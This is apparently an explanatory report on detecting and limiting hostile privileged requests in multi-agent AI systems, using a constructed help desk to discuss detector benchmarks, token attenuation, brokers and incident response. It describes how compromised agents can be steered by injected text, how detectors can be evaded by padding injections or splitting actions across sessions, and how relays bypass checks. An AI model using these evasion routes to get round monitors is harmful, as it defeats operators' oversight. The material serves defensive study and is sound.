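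In the constructed example, 5 of 2,000 privileged requests (0.25%) are hostile. At that rate, the *StepShield* judge's precision would be about 4%. An operator who doesn't know the true rate can calculate precision for several plausible rates.

### Average precision

Average precision is more informative than AUC, which can't reveal this problem because it stays the same however rare attacks are. To calculate average precision, a tester ranks all requests from most to least suspicious and, at each hostile request, works out what share of the requests down to that point are hostile. The tester then averages those shares. If the only three hostile requests rank 1st, 4th and 10th, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/4 + 3/10) / 3, or 60%.

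Now suppose 1,000 harmless requests rank first among the 100,000 constructed delegations, and the 5 hostile ones come next. Each hostile request ranks above 99% of the harmless ones, so the AUC is 0.99. The shares are 1/1,001, 2/1,002 and so on up to 5/1,005, which gives an average precision of 0.3%. A random ranking would score about 0.005%, so the detector is about 60 times better than guessing. But an analyst working down the list would still check 1,000 harmless requests before reaching the first hostile one.

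### Old detectors under a fairer test

In July 2026 Larroche published tests of Pikachu, Euler and Argus, three detectors of lateral movement. Like a monitor of delegations, they look for anomalous edges in a graph. The main dataset covers 58 days on a real network of about 16,000 computers at Los Alamos, where a security team simulated an intrusion. Larroche's version contains 369.6 million events, of which 702 are malicious.

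| Detector | AUC, originally reported | AUC, new test | Average precision, originally reported | Average precision, new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pikachu | 94% | 78.3% | Not reported | 0.00% |
| Euler | 99.1% | 98.0% | 5.23% | 0.02% |
| Argus | 99.8% | 98.4% | 32.27% | 0.09% |

Argus's AUC hardly changed, but its average precision fell by a factor of more than 350. At an AUC of 98.4%, about 5.8 million harmless events still scored higher than a typical malicious one. No security team could work through Argus's alerts, although it did far better than a random ranking, whose average precision would be about 0.0002%.

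The results were also poor on a second dataset, OpTC, which records simulated attacks on a simulated company network. Argus's developers had reported an average precision of 80.74%, but in the new test it was 3.36% for all malicious events and 0.01% for lateral movement alone. The AUC for lateral movement was 43%, worse than guessing. Argus also had a lower AUC than the two detectors its developers had reported it outperformed.

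Larroche used the best settings from the original papers, so developers might improve the results somewhat by tuning the detectors for the new test sets. Average precision can also make a detector look worse than it is in practice. Almost all the malicious events at Los Alamos came from one computer during one intrusion, so an analyst who found a few of them could probably uncover the rest, but would first have to find those few among the false alarms.

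### Filtering with knowledge of the attack

The original tests were easier partly because they left out many harmless events. At Los Alamos, the simulated attackers used a login protocol called NTLM, and Euler and Argus were tested only on NTLM logins. This removed potential false alarms without removing any of the attack. A real attacker could use another protocol, so a defender couldn't safely ignore other logins. Pikachu's test left out a random selection of users whose accounts the attackers had not compromised, which a defender couldn't do without already knowing which accounts were safe.

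Labelling caused further problems in OpTC, which came with a description of each attack but no labels for individual events. Earlier researchers had counted every connection from a compromised computer as malicious, which gave about 25,000 malicious connections. Larroche checked the logs against the description and found only 1,359 malicious connections, of which 249 were lateral movement. Under the broader labels, a detector that flagged a compromised computer's ordinary traffic was credited with detecting an attack. A tester at the constructed help desk would make the same mistake by labelling all of a compromised Intake's requests as hostile, including its routine address lookups.

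Examining only privileged requests also removes harmless events, but a company can do it fairly by defining privileged requests from the agents' permissions before any attack and applying the same definition to live traffic. Larroche similarly recommends dropping connections to outside addresses from OpTC, because lateral movement by definition happens inside a network. It would be unfair for testers to keep only role grants after learning that the attackers had asked for roles, or to calculate recall without counting the hostile requests that the selection excluded.

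### Detecting errors in an escape room

Tests of lateral movement detectors don't show how well anomaly detection works on agents. *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from 5,200 traces of agents solving text-based escape rooms. One agent picks out the real clue from fakes, another solves the mathematics or programming problem in it, and a third uses the answer to adjust an instrument. In the hardest rooms, a planner also chooses the order of the puzzles. The agents ran on five models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4. The program that generates the rooms also generates the correct answers, so it can label every action right or wrong without a human judge.

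The anomalies in this benchmark are errors rather than attacks. An agent might choose a fake clue or convert a unit incorrectly, but nobody is trying to control it, and no agent uses another to obtain a permission. A compromised Intake agent might ask for an administrator role without making any errors of this kind. The benchmark can therefore measure how well detectors find abnormal actions in a group of specialised agents, but not how well they would find hostile privileged requests.

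Ma and colleagues tested 25 detection methods on 17,180 actions, 19.68% of which were wrong. Performance depended heavily on how many labelled examples a method had.

| What the detector learned from | Best method | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | Gemma 4 E4B, a small language model | 0.60 |
| Normal actions only | DOMINANT, a graph neural network | 0.70 |
| Normal actions and a few labelled errors | DeepSAD, a neural network | 0.80 |
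| Full labels | XGBoost, a set of decision trees | 0.88 |

G-Safeguard, the graph neural network that learns from labelled attackers, scored 0.83 with full labels. XGBoost, which used no graph, scored higher. Its features included response times, token counts and a numerical summary of the agents' text. BlindGuard scored 0.42, worse than guessing, perhaps partly because the escape-room agents have different jobs. It is also designed to find attackers rather than mistakes.

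Even the best methods' reported results may be too high. Ma and colleagues divided individual actions at random between training and testing, so a detector could learn from some actions in a room and be tested on others from the same room. They also used the number of errors in the test set to turn the detectors' scores into alerts, but an operator wouldn't know that number. Using it affects their F1 scores but not their AUC figures.

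Detection also varied with the model that ran the agents. Errors by DeepSeek-R1 were generally easier to find than errors by the GPT models. One detector based on a language model had an AUC nearly 0.38 higher on the easiest model than on the hardest. Methods trained on labelled errors varied less, but their training data included actions by all five models. Ma and colleagues leave open whether a detector trained on one model's behaviour would work on another's, which a company would need to know if it replaced the model behind its agents.

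When several errors occurred in the same puzzle, detectors often missed the first one. Average recall across all methods was 29% for the first error and 47% for those in the middle. If attacks follow the same pattern, an alert may point to an agent that passed the problem along instead of the one where it began.

### Benchmarks that detectors can solve by accident

Larroche's results show the need for standardized tests. Mateo-Torrejón and Sánchez-Macián (2026) offer one in GAMMAF, a framework for benchmarking graph-based monitors of multi-agent systems. A shared test makes scores comparable, but a flaw in it can inflate the scores of all the detectors.

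Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in their own benchmark, *CatchBench*, which contains 1,187 agent configurations and 1,162 recorded runs. In one task, a detector has to decide which of an agent's capabilities go beyond what its job requires. In one of the six data sources, a rule that accepted the first capability on each list and flagged the rest found all 510 excess capabilities without a false alarm, because the program that prepared that source had always listed the necessary capability first.

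Flagging every capability in every configuration gave an F1 of 0.60. A scanner that combined five rules did only slightly better, at 0.65, and a language-model judge scored about 0.70.

Attacks and faults that researchers insert can leave similar traces. Zhao and colleagues planted faults in recorded runs by changing which earlier step an action depended on. In one set, the edit broke a pattern that every genuine run followed, so a check for that pattern found all the faults. They decided not to count results on their planted faults as evidence of a detector's ability.

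Graph features can also seem useful only because a simpler feature, such as run size, was modeled poorly. On a set of software-engineering runs, Zhao and colleagues predicted failure from the size of each run, then added features describing how the run's steps depended on each other. The added features raised the AUC by 0.147 when the size model was linear, but with a more flexible size model the difference was −0.005, too small to distinguish from zero. Failed runs in that set tended to be shorter, and the linear model hadn't fully captured this.

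Abbasi and colleagues found shortcuts in both of the security benchmarks they used. In AgentDrift's training data, the text "2026" appeared in 74% of harmless runs but only 5% of attacked ones. In AgentDojo, searching for five fixed phrases from the attacks gave an AUC of 0.998. A detector that read the full text scored 0.996 on AgentDojo after training there, but 0.52 after training on AgentDrift. None of the detectors they trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on AgentDojo. AlignmentCheck, which they hadn't trained on either benchmark, scored 0.93, possibly because it judges whether an action serves the user's request. However, Meta had evaluated it on AgentDojo during development, so that score may be too high.

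An attacker may also be able to exploit such shortcuts. The logistic regression relied partly on the length of the text that tools returned, and its recall fell from 77% to 3% when Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to each injected passage. They didn't check whether the longer injections would still deceive an agent.

### Designing a test for privileged requests

A convincing test would need agents with different permissions, as in the constructed help desk. An attack should count as successful only if it leads to an action that the attacker had no right to cause. The attackers should try every route between the agents, including relays through the orchestrator and notes in shared memory. Some attacks should take effect only in a later session, since Chu found no benchmark that covers such attacks. Testers should label failed attacks separately, because operators may reasonably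 disagree about whether an alert for a failed attack is a false alarm.

Testers should choose the harmless requests as carefully as the attacks. These requests should cover a full business cycle and include rare events such as audits and genuine role grants. Some hostile requests should be paired with legitimate ones that have exactly the same wording and can be distinguished only by their origin or an identity check. These pairs would expose detectors that rely on wording. Testers should report the false positive rate for these hard cases separately and describe the mix of harmless requests behind any precision figure.

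The test must also include enough harmless requests to measure a low false positive rate. One of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors raised no false alarms on 825 harmless runs, but that result is consistent with a true rate of up to 0.4%. In the constructed company with 2,000 privileged requests a day, that rate would mean about eight false alarms a day. A detector would have to process about 6,000 harmless privileged requests without a false alarm to establish with reasonable confidence that it would raise no more than one a day.

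Attacks can be more common in the test than in real life. Testers can run several hundred attacks to measure recall, then use the formula to calculate precision at realistic rates. This is more reliable than discarding most of the attacks to imitate a low rate. When Abbasi and colleagues discarded attacks to reach a 2% rate, the range of uncertainty around one detector's score was about 2.5 times as wide.

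Training should end before the first attack, and the developers should fix the alert threshold before they see any test data. The test period should include a change of model, a new agent and some unfamiliar tools. In one of Abbasi and colleagues' experiments, hiding all the tool names raised the false positive rate of a logistic regression from 19% to 66%, and that of a more complex detector, which used the sequence of tool calls, from 5% to 74%. The more complex detector had looked better than the regression on runs with familiar tools, but it was worse at ranking attacks when no tools were familiar. Hiding some tool names during training largely prevented this reversal.

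The company should compare each detector with simple alternatives, such as an alert for every grant of the administrator role, a score based on message length, and an edge baseline like the one for the constructed help desk. If a graph neural network doesn't outperform these, the company has little reason to run it.

People other than a detector's developers should design the attacks used to test it. They should know how the detector works and be free to reword requests, add padding or spread an attack over several days. Only one of the 11 evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited tested a detector against attackers who adapted to it.

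The results should include average precision and the number of alerts per day. They should also include the share of whole attacks the detector caught, since one alert may be enough to uncover a chain of requests. For each attack, testers should record whether the alert came before or after the privileged action, because a late alert can help an investigator but can't prevent the action.

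## Limiting delegated authority and responding to alerts

A monitor would have much less to detect if a hijacked agent could never do more than its task requires. Dantuluri and Sundi argue that developers should assume an attacker controls everything an agent's model writes, then ask whether the agent can still exceed the authority delegated to it. In a hypothetical help desk that passed this test, the Accounts agent would refuse to restore an administrator role in response to a stranger's ticket, however the Intake agent worded the request. This is a serious objection to anomaly detection, because a fixed check takes little compute, stops the action before it does harm, and doesn't require anyone to decide whether the request was unusual.

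### Attenuation along a chain

Attenuation is the rule that each delegation may narrow the authority passed on but never widen it. The authority at the end of a chain is the intersection of what all the links allow, meaning the permissions they have in common. Suppose the constructed help desk sets these limits for a ticket from an unverified customer:

| Link in the constructed chain | What it allows |
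|---|---|
| The ticket | Read this customer's record; look up this customer's account; reset its password |
| Orchestrator | Anything the desk handles, including role grants |
| Intake | Request records, account look-ups and password resets |
| Accounts | Look up accounts; reset passwords; grant roles |

All four links allow only an account look-up and a password reset for this one customer, so Accounts refuses the role grant. It also refuses if Intake gets the orchestrator to relay the request, because the chain still begins with the ticket. An edge baseline could miss this relayed request. If an employee confirms that the customer is an administrator, the company's identity-checking software can issue a wider grant for that ticket. This follows the rule because the extra authority comes from outside the chain of agents.

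Taken literally, attenuation would forbid all privileged requests. Intake can't reset passwords, so it would have no permission to reset them that it could pass on. The constructed limits avoid this problem by letting Intake pass on a permission for one ticket without connecting Intake to the password tool.

*Bounded Agents*, by the independent researcher Xabier Muruaga, applies the intersection to three lists at each step: resources, types of action and classes of data. Prohibitions accumulate instead, so a ban at any link also applies to every later link. *AGENTCAP* (2026) describes a system that rejects any attempt to widen authority as malformed. For each request, the system rechecks every link back to the original grant instead of reusing earlier results.

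### Recording who acts for whom

Software can carry these limits in an access token, a digital pass that a program presents to a service. *RFC 8693*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines a standard way to exchange one token for another. In the constructed help desk, Intake would send its token to an authorization server and receive a new one for use with Accounts. The new token could name the ticket's author as the subject and Intake as the current actor, with the orchestrator nested inside as an earlier actor.

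The standard also allows impersonation, in which the new token identifies only the subject. Accounts could not then distinguish Intake from the customer, and its log would not record the agents' part in the request. A company that wants to monitor delegations should therefore use tokens that name the actor.

Under the standard, a service may consider only the subject and the current actor when it decides whether to grant access. Earlier actors are "informational only". If the orchestrator relays Intake's request, Accounts can't refuse it on the grounds that Intake was involved, but a monitor can still use that fact in its score.

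OAuth 2.0 token exchange can produce a narrower token, but the standard doesn't require it to. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that the standard also lacks common rules for extending and checking a chain of actors over several exchanges. Their draft proposes an identifier that stays the same throughout a task and, in its stronger versions, a signed proof from each actor. Like other signatures, these proofs would show which agents took part but not whether the request was legitimate.

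### A broker between agents and tools

Developers often have to add these limits themselves. In August 2026 Dantuluri and Sundi reported that LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, none of which is presented as an authorization system, had no built-in limits on delegated authority. They found partial limits in MCP's authorization rules, which restrict each token to one server but don't narrow authority as one agent delegates to another. They ran a scripted agent in LangGraph, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read MCP's specification.

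Dantuluri and Sundi then built a broker, a program that checks every tool call before it reaches the tool. For each delegation, the broker issues a short-lived token that covers only the subtask and works only for the receiving agent. They simulated 2,000 delegations in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised subagent that had inherited a broad credential could perform all 8,100. With the broker, a compromised subagent could perform 1.5 on average. Each check took about 2.6 millionths of a second.

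The reduction is this large mainly because each subtask in the simulation needed only one or two actions and the broker allowed nothing else. A real task may need many more, and someone has to specify them correctly. The tests also didn't use a live language model, and the broker isn't yet part of any of the frameworks. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles.

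The broker must correctly identify the calling agent. In one test, an attacker who could present the victim agent's identity was able to use that agent's stolen token. The broker also does not check why an agent makes a request, so it would accept a hostile request within the limits of a valid token.

### Combinations of permitted actions

An agent with permission to read confidential documents and send outside email can combine the two to steal data. Attenuation doesn't prevent this if the last agent in the chain still has both permissions. *Bounded Agents* therefore adds a list of prohibited combinations. Software outside the model records the types of action used in a session and blocks any action that would complete a prohibited pair. It can also block longer sequences, such as reading a document, copying it to a file and sending the file to a colleague.

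Muruaga tested this on AgentDojo by inserting the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one, to simulate a fully compromised model. Between 75% and 100% of attempted data thefts succeeded without a defence, depending on the kind of work, and none succeeded with the checks. On another benchmark, InjecAgent, the checks blocked all 544 attempted data thefts, but 39.9% succeeded when Muruaga removed one pair from the list.

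The checks were much weaker against single harmful actions within the agent's permissions. On InjecAgent, 60.4% of these still succeeded. A wrongly authorised role grant at the constructed help desk would be such an action.

The limits also stopped some legitimate work. The share of users' tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the system enforced every rule and refused actions that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person approved those actions. In the stricter setting, the share fell by 18.8 points for banking tasks and 4.0 points for travel tasks.

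Choosing which combinations of actions to prohibit takes some care. The constructed help desk couldn't prohibit reading a record and then replying to a customer, because most tickets need both, but it could prohibit exporting many records and then replying. An attacker could still evade that rule by splitting the two actions between sessions, since the system starts a new history for each session.

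### Changing ServiceNow's settings

Companies can impose some limits with the software they already have. After demonstrating how one ServiceNow agent could recruit another, AppOmni advised customers to run privileged tools in supervised mode, so that a person reviews each action before it happens. Privileged tools include those that send email or create, read, change or delete records. Administrators should also leave off a setting, disabled by default, that makes all of an agent's tools run without supervision if any one of them does.

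AppOmni also recommends putting agents with different jobs in separate teams. This would have stopped the agent that categorised tickets from recruiting the agent that managed records. A compromised agent could still misuse its own team's capabilities, so each team should have only the agents its task requires. Customers can make these changes without buying AppOmni's monitoring product.

Limiting agents to the permissions of the person using them would not have stopped the ServiceNow attack, because that person was an administrator. An agent's permissions also have to be limited to what its task requires. For example, an agent categorising one ticket doesn't need permission to read another.

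### What these limits leave for detection

Some attacks need no more authority than the task itself requires. An attacker who fools the employee checking identities will get a valid grant. A compromised Intake could also send customers false information in its replies, and no permission check would catch this.

Grants also have to allow more access than a task is known to need when it starts, and a compromised agent can use the extra access. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, explain that an agent may discover which resource or tool it needs only after seeing intermediate results.

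The policies may be wrong or missing. Muruaga's experiment with one missing pair shows how much one omission can matter. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey of 7,973 live MCP servers in which more than 40% offered tools without authentication. An operator who believes a limit is in place may not discover the gap until an agent uses it. A monitor gives the operator another chance to notice it.

Detection can identify an attacker even when fixing a weakness has already prevented the theft. In an experiment on stolen credentials, Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, gave a small language model the task of exporting protected records from a test server that leaked a key. The model succeeded in all 20 sessions. Removing the leak stopped every export. Leaving a fake key in its place could not reduce exports further, but it identified the attacker in 19 of 20 sessions and let the system cut off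 its access.

Limits on authority can also make detection easier. A token that names each actor provides the sender, the originating user and part of the request's history, and a compromised agent can't change these fields without invalidating the token. Refused requests can give an early warning of a compromise.

### Matching the response to the alert

The operator then has to decide what to do about an alert. The choice depends on how harmful the action would be and how strong the evidence is. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, describes several options between allowing and denying an action, including pausing it, asking a person, narrowing the agent's permissions and undoing a completed step. At the constructed help desk, the responses might range from a brief delay to a complete shutdown:

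| Response | What the constructed help desk does | Cost if the alert is false |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a person | Holds a role grant while an employee checks the ticket | A short delay |
| Block one request | Refuses the role grant | One administrator stays locked out |
| Cut an edge | Stops Intake from writing to Accounts | Password resets need another route |
| Revoke an agent's tokens | Stops Intake from using any service | New tickets go unanswered |
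| Contain the whole system | Suspends all the agents and outgoing messages | The desk closes |

Asking a person to approve a request works only if that person has the evidence and time to decide. The testers in Anthropic's study usually let a clearly dangerous command through. The employee should see the original ticket and the identity check, not just Intake's request. In *Bounded Agents*, each approval works once and only for the exact action and details approved, so an agent can't obtain approval for one account and use it on another.

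Blocking a request prevents the immediate harm but leaves a compromised agent free to try again. A second attempt soon after a refusal would justify a stronger response.

### Cutting an edge without stopping other work

Withdrawing one agent's right to delegate to another can disable more than the operator intended. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define which agents should lose their authority:

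agents to revoke = reach(G) − reach(G without e)

G is the graph of delegations, e is the edge the operator removes, and reach is the set of agents connected to an original source of authority. An agent loses its authority only if every path to it uses the removed edge.

In the constructed help desk, the orchestrator can delegate to Intake, Records and Accounts, and Intake can delegate to Records and Accounts. Cutting the delegation edge from Intake to Accounts should leave Accounts working for the orchestrator. A simpler system that revokes everything downstream of the edge would disable Accounts for everyone.

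Liu and colleagues tested this on recorded delegations from LangGraph workflows. In 320 cases where a shared agent still had another valid source of authority, their method always kept the agent running, while the simpler method always disabled it. These results follow from the definitions, so the test mainly shows that software can apply the formula to real delegation records.

Operators who cut several edges at once have to calculate their combined effect. If the company cut both edges into Accounts but checked each cut separately, each check would treat the other edge as intact, and Accounts would wrongly keep its authority. In random graphs, combining separate results missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases. Cutting an edge can also miss agents run by another organisation if the revocation applies only within the organisation that made the cut.

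Intake can still send requests through the orchestrator after the edge is cut, so the operator should also hold the orchestrator's privileged requests that trace back to Intake or the suspicious ticket.

### Revoking an agent's tokens

Revocation is appropriate when the evidence points to the agent itself, for example when the monitor links several hostile requests to Intake. It may not take full effect immediately. Jones and colleagues note that a token obtained by exchange isn't closely tied to the original, so revoking Intake's token may leave a token derived from it working. *AGENTCAP* avoids this by checking for revocation at every link. Short token lifetimes also help. In one of the standard's examples, the new token expires after a minute. But Zhou and Zhang warn that an agent may keep working on a task after the agent that delegated it changes its plan, and that stored results can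 remain available after access to their source ends.

In one of Ghifiardi's tests of automatic revocation, the system refused an attacker's valid token within 303 milliseconds of the start of the login that triggered the alert, while a legitimate program completed all 100 of its requests. In another test, the system cut off a legitimate agent that had the correct key but chose a fake one that looked leaked. The tests were small and used models with at most 9.7 billion parameters, so they don't show how often a stronger agent would make this mistake. Ghifiardi recommends narrow, reversible responses, such as the 15-minute revocation used in the experiments.

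Even short revocations add up when most alerts are false. The hypothetical company with 2,000 privileged requests a day had about 20 false alarms daily. If each one suspended an agent for 15 minutes, the agents would lose about five hours of work in total. Holding only the suspicious requests for review would delay 20 legitimate requests by five minutes each. The company could reserve automatic revocation for the strongest evidence, such as a request signed with a key it had already reported stolen.

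### Containing a serious attack and tracing its effects

If several agents may be compromised, the operator may have to act before finding the source. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recommends revoking the agents' credentials, blocking outgoing traffic, turning off automatic forwarding and making shared storage read-only. These steps stop the agents from using their authority or spreading hostile text. Staff should also preserve the logs, prompts, tool descriptions and memory as evidence before they clean anything.

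Investigators can then follow the delegation graph forward from the hostile ticket to find what it affected. At the constructed help desk, they would look for roles that Accounts granted, records that agents read, and notes and replies that agents saved or sent. Investigators should remove any unauthorised administrator role before deleting any hostile notes.

Some of this cleaning can be automated. *PropGuard* (2026) describes a system that finds the agent where the hostile influence entered, repairs its memory or other affected state, and writes a new response to the original task. The system then reruns the later work using that response. This works better for a wrong answer that spread through a discussion than for an action outside the system, such as a payment.

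In *AIR*, Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) had agents use their own tools to repair the effects of their unsafe actions, then write a rule to block similar plans. Detection, repair and prevention each succeeded more than 90% of the time in tests with three types of agent. But a compromised agent shouldn't control its own repair, since the attacker may still control the agent. At the constructed help desk, separate software or an employee should remove the role and check Intake's memory.

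The agents should get their authority back gradually. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* advises staff to replace the credentials, check the access policies and run a limited trial before restoring network and messaging access. Intake might first classify tickets without sending anything, then answer routine questions, and finally regain its connection to Accounts.
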